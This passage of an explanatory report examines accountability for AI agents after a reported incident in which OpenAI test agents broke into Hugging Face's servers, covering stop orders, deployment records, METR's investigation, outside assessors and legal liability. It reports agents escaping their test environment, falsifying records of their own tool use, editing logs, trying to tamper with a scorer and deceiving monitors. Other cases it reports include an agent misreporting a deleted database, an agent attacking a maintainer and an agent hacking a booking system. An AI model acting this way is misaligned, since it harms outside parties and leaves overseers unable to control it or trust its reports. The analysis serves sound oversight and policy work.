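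There is much less time when an agent is already doing harm. A judge would be quick to rule within a day, but agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take thousands of actions in that time. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is also a demanding standard, which the theft of one company's private code would probably not meet. If an emergency order expired after, say, 72 hours unless a court confirmed it, it would combine the speed of the House bill with much of the protection in Anthropic's. The government would then have to justify the shutdown, rather than the company having to challenge it.

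### Does the power to stop bring a duty to use it?

The power to order a stop gives a party authority, and perhaps ability, but the party is answerable for failing to act only if it also had knowledge and a duty. OpenAI's 30-minute rule creates a duty, so a responder who lets a test run past that limit should have to explain why. The company should also protect anyone who pauses a test in good faith and turns out to be wrong, because engineers who expect trouble for delaying a release will look for reasons to call an alert false.

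The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point. The Secretary "may" order a stop, so an official who knew about a dangerous incident and did nothing would not clearly have broken the law. Congress would receive a report on each order but none on a decision not to give one. Requiring a short written explanation whenever the Secretary declines to act on a covered incident would let Congress question the reasoning.

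The bill also requires companies to keep a switch but does not require them to use it on their own initiative, although the department's rules could add that duty. Without that duty, a company might wait for an order, since a voluntary shutdown costs money and a forced one gives it somebody to blame. It could later argue that the government knew about the incident and did not ask it to stop. A forum should give that argument little weight, because the company will usually know first, as OpenAI did by more than three weeks, and can pause one test without consulting two cabinet departments and the head of national intelligence.

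If the government orders a stop, each party should answer for the consequences of its own decisions. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent fails because the Secretary has shut down the model it runs on. The Secretary should explain why a smaller measure would not have been enough. The developer should explain any failure to warn the hospital or to offer an earlier version of the model, and the hospital should explain why it had no other way to schedule its patients.

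## What must the records show, and who can check them?

When a government shutdown leaves a hospital without its scheduling agent, a forum has to find out who decided what before it can ask anyone for reasons. Recollections are unreliable because people forget, change jobs or describe events in their own favour. A deployment record is the stored evidence of who launched an agent, what scope it was given, who supervised it and what it did. A company may already hold all of this evidence, but in separate places, with the approval in an email, the permissions in an account system and the actions in a log that expires after a month.

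### What a useful record contains

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for the agent from day to day? |
| Approver | Who agreed to its use, and when? |
| Purpose | What result did the approver expect? |
| Model and harness version | Which builders' decisions shaped its behaviour that day? |
| Scope | Which actions did the approver permit, and which did the credentials permit? |
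| Supervisor | Who had the job of watching it at the time? |
| Alerts and responses | Who heard of a problem, when, and what did they do? |
| Actions | What did the agent do, and when? |
| Stop orders | Who ordered a stop, when, and what kept running? |

Everything from the owner to the supervisor can go into the record before the agent starts. A register of agents may already hold some of it. Writing down the purpose early is important because someone who writes it after an accident will be tempted to make it fit what happened. The recorded version needs updating because a supplier can change the model or the harness without the deployer doing anything. The agent a manager approved in March may behave differently in April.

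Records of alerts should give the time of every step. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run ended about two and a half hours after that. These times show that most of the delay came after the review began. If the record gave only the start and end times, a reader might blame the monitoring for the delay of nearly three hours.

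### An invented incident

Suppose a ferry company uses an AI agent to refund passengers after a cancelled sailing. One Saturday the company cancels the 9 a.m. ferry, and the agent also refunds passengers on ferries that sailed normally.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Nair, head of customer service |
| Approver | Reed, operations director, 3 March |
| Purpose | Refund passengers whose sailing the company has cancelled |
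| Model and harness version | Approved with harness 2.3; supplier installed harness 2.4 on 12 March; same model throughout |
| Scope | Up to £200 per refund, no daily total, until 30 June |
| Supervisor | Costa, duty manager, 08:00 to 20:00 on 14 March |
| Alerts and responses | 10:05: bank reports unusual refunds to the duty phone. 10:20: duty phone replies "Expected, sailing cancelled" |
| Actions | 09:40 to 11:32: 412 refunds, 310 of them for ferries that sailed |
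| Stop orders | 11:30: Nair orders a stop after a passenger calls. 11:32: bank cancels the agent's credential; nothing kept running |

Reed has to explain why the agent had no daily limit. Costa has to explain the reply to the bank, although a real cancellation had made a burst of refunds look normal. The supplier should say what it changed in harness 2.4, and Nair should say why the agent kept running on a version nobody at the company had approved.

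If the records left out the approver and the supervisor, a forum could still count every refund, but it couldn't identify Reed, who accepted an agent with no daily limit. It couldn't identify Costa either, because several managers share the duty phone. The only employee still named would be Nair, who stopped the agent.

OpenAI's public chronology of the July break-in has the same gap, because it doesn't identify, even by role, who approved the restart on 7 July.

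### Why an agent must not write its own record

If the ferry company fills in the list of actions by asking the agent what it did, the list may be wrong. Operator gave the wrong price for Fowler's eggs in its own account, and Replit's agent told Lemkin that a database could not be recovered when it could. Those may have been mistakes, but the agents in the July break-in falsified records on purpose.

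METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the break-in. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had falsified entries about their own use of tools. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR found very little sign that the agents were trying to mislead people, but a false entry misleads an investigator whatever its purpose.

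All the false entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. This is only partly reassuring, because more careful falsification would be harder to find. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

Agents also edited log files on the machines where they were working. The transcripts were unaffected because a separate mechanism recorded them, and METR found no agent that had changed an earlier entry. This is good evidence for keeping logs in a system that the agent has no permission to alter.

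But separate storage protects an entry only after it arrives, and the entries in those 96 transcripts were already false by then. The best evidence of an action usually comes from the system that received it. The ferry company's bank has a list of the refunds it paid, and comparing that list with the agent's transcript would expose a false entry. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. He thinks agents are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, so companies have some time to do this.

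### Making changes visible

People can falsify records too. Suppose that on Monday Reed changes "no daily total" to "daily total of £5,000". A tamper-evident log would reveal the change. For each entry, the logging system calculates a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same hash, and any change to the text produces a different one. Each calculation also includes the previous hash:

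**hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)**

Each log entry has a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash makes the next one wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor receives a hash on Sunday and someone then rewrites an earlier entry, the auditor can show on Tuesday that the log has changed.

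The method doesn't show whether an entry was originally true or whether somebody left something out. METR had to deal with gaps because resets of the agents' working environments had erased an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. To see how much else was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for their origin. They traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely agent. Any investigator can do a similar check when two systems have recorded the same events.

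The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could move an action from one supervisor's shift to another's, or from before an alert to after it.

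### How far to trust an agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of what information it had. In July, many agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, which makes it hard to argue that they had mistaken it for part of the test. METR also looked for evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although some of the same agents falsified records of their tool use.

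But an agent's reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and it can contain false statements about the world, like those that misled Anthropic's monitors. If the ferry company's agent had written "the duty manager has approved these refunds", only a record of what the duty manager did could confirm it.

The records are also too long for people to read in full. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR reports that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied.

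Precise figures about motives therefore need some caution. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, Sol classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications in detail. Reasoning is most useful for finding actions to check in other records.

### Knowing what happened but not who was behind it

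Reconstruction establishes what happened and in what order, and attribution connects those events to a person or an organisation. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident in detail, recovering about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But it did not know whose agents had carried them out, and it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. Comparing the two companies' records connected the actions to OpenAI.

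Attribution was also the problem in February 2026 at matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. An AI agent submitted a change to the code, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The submission, the rejection and the post were all public, so anyone could see what the agent had done. But its owner was unknown, so Shambaugh could not ask them whether they had told it to write the post or knew that it had.

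An agent identifier is meant to fill this gap. It is a code that an agent presents to the services it uses and that can be traced to whoever is responsible for the agent. The code need not reveal a name. It could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can write down but only certain authorities can match to an owner. Shambaugh could then have reported the code to its issuer, and a court could have ordered the issuer to identify the owner.

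Identifiers work only for agents that present them. The July agents were using stolen credentials and were not supposed to be on the internet, so Hugging Face could hardly have expected them to identify themselves. OpenAI could have labelled all traffic leaving its test network, but it believed the network had no way out. A website could refuse agents without an identifier, but it would first have to recognise them as agents.

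The main objection to agent identifiers is privacy. If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn that one person had looked for a debt adviser, a cancer clinic and a new job. The issuer's list of owners would attract hackers, and a government could use it to find its critics. People have long been able to publish anonymously, and requiring an identifier for every agent that posts text would make that harder.

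Using a different code for each website would prevent most of the tracking, and requiring a court order would limit who could see the owner's name. In their 2023 paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues suggested keeping identifiers optional in general but letting other parties insist on one before a high-stakes interaction, such as a payment. That is a sensible place to begin, because shops already ask for identification when money is involved, and an agent that only reads public pages can do less harm. An optional identifier would not have helped Shambaugh unless the site that hosted the code or the blog had required one.

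### Who can demand the record?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, though they cover only high-risk systems and will not start before December 2027. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, a log might comply without naming an approver or a supervisor.

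Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. Anthropic's January 2026 incident came to light only in September, about eight months later. It happened in a test, which the Act would not cover, but a mistake by an agent that screens job applicants could go unnoticed for just as long. A regulator can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons, but the logging articles do not give the same right to an applicant the agent rejected.

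American states have concentrated on reports of serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

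Most incidents that California's law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. The break-in might fit another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that category excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply, but lawyers could still disagree about whether the break-in showed a materially greater risk.

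The California report can also be brief. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. This may be enough to alert an official, but the official won't learn from it who approved a test or dismissed a warning. New York's shorter deadline will bring earlier reports, probably with more mistakes. METR was still revising its understanding of the July break-in three weeks after it began work, so a first report needs a fuller follow-up.

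State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Such a request doesn't disclose anything by itself, but it makes it harder for a company to excuse losing them later as routine. Two House Democrats asked for OpenAI's incident log, and the company replied with a letter that did not include it. Individual members of Congress can't issue a subpoena, so a company can choose how much to tell them.

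Congress can also question outsiders. On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR was well placed to describe the agents in the July break-in, but it had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled them.

### Six days at OpenAI

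OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July. They planned a two-day visit to OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after their draft reports described gaps in the data.

| Visit | Material available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message-board data arrived late on the last day | The team could not draw confident conclusions |
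| 5 and 6 August | The same transcripts, with time to study the message board | The team found that it had only a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | The team had just over 90% of the activity on the message board, and discovered the falsified records |

On 3 August, METR offered either to wait for broader data or to continue with what it had and state the limitations. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take much longer. OpenAI later found that the early transcripts' coverage was roughly 30%, and it then supplied most of what was missing. It deserves credit for that. But if the investigation had ended after either of the first two visits, the public would not have learned from it that some of the transcripts were false.

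The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the misuse that an OpenAI team had noticed in May and the theft of OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July. The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell within the period, but the seven agreed questions covered only the models, their instructions and their behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. Although the report covers the agents' actions at length, it therefore contains almost nothing about who could have stopped them.

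OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details about the research model's training. The published report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what is noted in the text. This is a useful safeguard, because readers would otherwise have to guess whether anything else important had been removed.

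METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgements while drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. This is a real weakness, since an investigator who depends on future invitations has a reason to be lenient. The findings about the agents are still credible, partly because many of them are embarrassing for OpenAI.

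### The case for finding root causes

METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of incidents like this one and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would either lead these investigations or review them thoroughly. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would establish how the agents behaved and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in the agents' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

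The access METR asks for goes well beyond what it had in August.

| Access METR wants | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
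| For the deepest work, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

The quick restart on 7 July supports METR's argument, because an investigation of the agents' training might have shown that OpenAI's repair did not fix the cause. It would also help a forum tell a mistake in setting up one test from a tendency that the developer had rewarded for months.

An outside investigation can be slow and may require access to training data, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. A company's own engineers would probably work faster and understand the system better, but they would be judging decisions made by their colleagues and managers.

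METR's questions are mainly about models, so even complete answers would not explain why somebody restarted the tests on 7 July. An investigation meant to establish accountability should also cover the approvals, the alerts and the decisions about whether to stop, and include interviews with the people who made them.

### Letting the checkers in beforehand

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give outsiders access without waiting for an incident. Anthropic's earlier terms let the company veto a review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under those terms, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers had to trust it not to use these powers.

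On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes about risk. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

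OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also published principles for outside assessors that month, which allow time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about poor supervision.

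In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

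Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will report its requests and any refusals. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It can bring disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

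Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be serious in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face, where about 95% of the agents ran on such a model. Under these terms, the committee would have learned what Transluce found about those agents, but Hugging Face and the public would not have.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards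 yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The critics are right about the difference. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. For accountability, staff messages may be the most important omission. If the responders on 27 June told their colleagues about the message board, or somebody objected to the restart on 7 July, the evidence is probably in such messages, and an assessor who sees only models and tests would miss it.

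Better access also doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version, which was less certain, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR, an outsider, had caught a misleading emphasis, but Brinsa complains that the public received its verdict without the evidence behind it.

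Each of these agreements is a contract between a developer and an assessor it has accepted, and gives no rights to the people an agent harms. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators, which could give Hugging Face access to internal information at Anthropic. It would still have no right to see OpenAI's records about the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

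## Who is legally liable when no person chose the act?

A lawsuit could get Hugging Face the relevant documents it has no right to demand from OpenAI now, because American courts can order each side to hand them over. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would not take legal action "at this time", according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* He added that US law needed amending to deal with such attacks. Others have since sued OpenAI. Their main difficulty is that liability usually depends on a person having done something wrong, and nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face.

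### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this difficulty long before AI agents existed, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument concerns machines that learn their own behaviour, and it has four steps:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine learns how to behave, its makers and operators sometimes have neither control nor foresight.
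3. The machine can't take the blame itself.
4. For some harmful acts, therefore, nobody is to blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

The usual answer is to judge the decisions people made about the system, rather than the system's own act. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues that a self-driving car works together with people who set its goals, watch how it performs and can change it. A court or other forum can judge those people's decisions even though they did not steer the car. Similarly, someone who lets a fierce dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they could not have predicted which one. For an AI agent, the relevant decisions are whether to deploy it, what to let it do and whether to stop it.

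The reply explains the Hugging Face case better than Matthias's argument does. Although the agents' route was unforeseen, someone chose to restart the tests on 7 July, after agents had already taken over a system outside the test.

Matthias's argument is stronger when everyone was careful. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. If the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and never seen it do anything similar, it would be hard to find a blameworthy decision. The argument also helps explain why blame can seem out of proportion, as when a tired engineer's minor oversight leads to an enormous loss.

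Such cases should become rarer as incidents accumulate. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports the lawyer Elimu Kajunju's view that only the first company this happened to could claim it didn't know. Liability doesn't always require blame, so the law can sometimes make a company pay even where Matthias is right. Four legal routes are the most obvious.

| Route | What a claimant or prosecutor must show |
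|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Someone knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, which caused a kind of harm that the law compensates |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of their work |
| Product liability | A product was defective when it left its maker, and the defect caused injury or damage |

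### Computer-crime law and intent

At a Senate hearing in September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the break-in, it would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But the law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee. Johnson reports that, under US Justice Department policy, a prosecutor using the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, must be ready to show that the accused knew at the time about the circumstances that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under current law.

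In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. Part of the CFAA covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that OpenAI may have been reckless when it gave a highly capable model a hacking task, switched off its safeguards and left it a restricted link to the outside world.

This argument's weakness is that the same provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so the access has to be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this requirement. In United States v. Morris (1991), a student released a program that spread across university and military computers and did far more harm than he expected. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a carmaker's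 remote update damaged customers' cars. Both defendants meant to reach other people's machines and misjudged the effect. OpenAI, however, meant its agents to stay inside the test. If a court followed the Perplexity ruling and treated the agents as tools, it might find that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's servers, but it would still need evidence that OpenAI intended to.

Even recklessness would be hard to prove. Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" when he opened an inquiry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). In law, the word usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The law professor Ryan Calo set a stricter test in an AFP report carried by eNCA, saying that a company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. The restart on 7 July might meet the usual test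 for recklessness, but nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI was nearly certain of an attack on an outsider.

The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. A user may tell an agent to hack, making the agent the user's instrument. A user may give a vague instruction that predictably leads to hacking, as perhaps happened with the fitness class. Or an agent may do something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated, which makes criminal intent hard to prove. The firm adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could change the answer in the third situation, and all three were present at OpenAI.

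A prosecutor might also rely on wilful blindness, the rule that people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The US Supreme Court held in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011) that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's responders investigated and repaired what they found in early July. They may have investigated too little, but that looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance.

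British law has a similar limit. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The law firm sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that does the damage. A separate offence in the Act covers recklessness about damage, but only if the defendant knew their actions were unauthorised.

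In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. As Alston & Bird note, the order created no new offence, so it does not help a prosecutor who can't prove intent.

### Negligence

Negligence suits the facts better because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the attack. Calo told Axios that if courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely under current law to hold its makers liable without fault. A claimant would therefore have to show that the company was careless in its testing, monitoring, safeguards or release. People still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI.

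California law generally requires people and companies to take ordinary care not to injure others. Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI failed to do so when it resumed hacking tests two days after discovering that an intruder had taken administrator control of its software service. That decision is easy to connect to the harm, because the agents could not have attacked anyone if they had not been running. A claim based on the advice of 27 June would be harder to make, because stopping one run might not have prevented the later ones.

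OpenAI could argue that it had fixed the flaw it knew about, and that the agents escaped through one nobody knew about. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. OpenAI had already seen agents break out of one closed environment, so it could have foreseen that they might break out again.

OpenAI might also say that it was no more careless than its competitors. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court found tugboats unfit for a coastal voyage because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings,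 even though most tugs didn't carry radios. OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitors on most of its internal coding agents, so a claimant could also hold it to its own practice.

Proving a loss that the law compensates may be the hardest part. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to award damages for financial losses when no one was injured and no property was damaged. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion, replace credentials and repair its systems. A court might treat compromised servers as damaged property, but it would struggle to put a price on copied code. OpenAI could also try to reduce any award by showing that Hugging Face was partly at fault. The agents used leaked credentials, and some of Hugging Face's security tools gave signals that the company did not connect in time.

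A claimant may not have to explain how the model works. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. It could draw a similar inference when agents from a supposedly sealed test turn up on another company's servers.

### Why an agent isn't an employee

In an opinion piece that eNCA quotes, the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee of the company had broken into Hugging Face. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The rule seems ideal for AI agents because it avoids arguments about whether the company could have foreseen the act.

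But somebody must first commit a wrong for the employer to answer for. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it owes Hugging Face no duties that it could breach. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, told AFP that he doesn't think courts are ready to find the necessary state of mind in anything that isn't human.

Weil's comparison also assumes that the employee was still doing the employer's work, which might not be true of someone who hacks another company to cheat on a test. But an employer can be liable even for an act it has forbidden if the employee was trying to do an assigned job, and the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set for them. If the tester had been human, Hugging Face would have a good but not certain argument against the employer.

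In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes extending the rule by treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls it and seeks to benefit from it. OpenAI would clearly meet both conditions when it runs its own tests. With a consumer product such as Operator, the company has most of the control and the user gets much of the benefit, so a court would have to decide how much of each is enough. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead propose that courts apply objective standards to the people and companies that use software, because software itself has no intentions.

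### Product liability

A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and American law lets bystanders as well as customers sue. But the research model that did most of the damage in July was never for sale, so it was not a product in the ordinary sense. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but tested it without the safeguards that customers receive. Hugging Face's complaint would be that OpenAI ran an experiment badly, which is a question of negligence.

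Product liability is a more natural route when a customer's agent goes wrong, as when Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. But American courts disagree on whether software is a product. They also tend to leave purely financial losses to the contract, which the vendor has usually written in its own favour.

Florida's pending suit against OpenAI may clarify the law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability and negligence among the state's claims. But the suit is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, so a victory for Florida would not decide what OpenAI owes a company that its agents attack.

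### The lawsuits over the break-in

The first suit over the break-in came on 29 September, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that the agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff", Hugging Face, was not doing anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and is not asking for damages.

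LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. The phrase "causes to be accessed" fits an agent better than the CFAA's wording does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The evidence of that knowledge is good for OpenAI's own network but much weaker for Hugging Face's.

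LASST must also show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. This argument has some precedent. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on the basis of staff time it had spent responding to the insurer's policy. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

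California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show such a loss. He sued on 16 November for public nuisance and for misleading the public about OpenAI's testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference could be important, since ignoring a sign requires knowing about it, while missing one may require only carelessness.

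The claim about misleading statements avoids the responsibility gap. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its tests. People wrote those assurances, so a court can decide whether they were true, and whether they misled anyone, without deciding who was responsible for the agents' acts.

In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The fines would come to little more than $200,000 if each incident counted as one violation, but could be far larger if each person OpenAI misled counted as one. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts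 and redacted documents. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out and that it will keep working with his office.

Other states are using similar laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its controls had violated consumer-protection rules, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. Most of these actions aim to change what OpenAI does next, and none would compensate Hugging Face.

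### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected the idea that a company's software is responsible for its own actions. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

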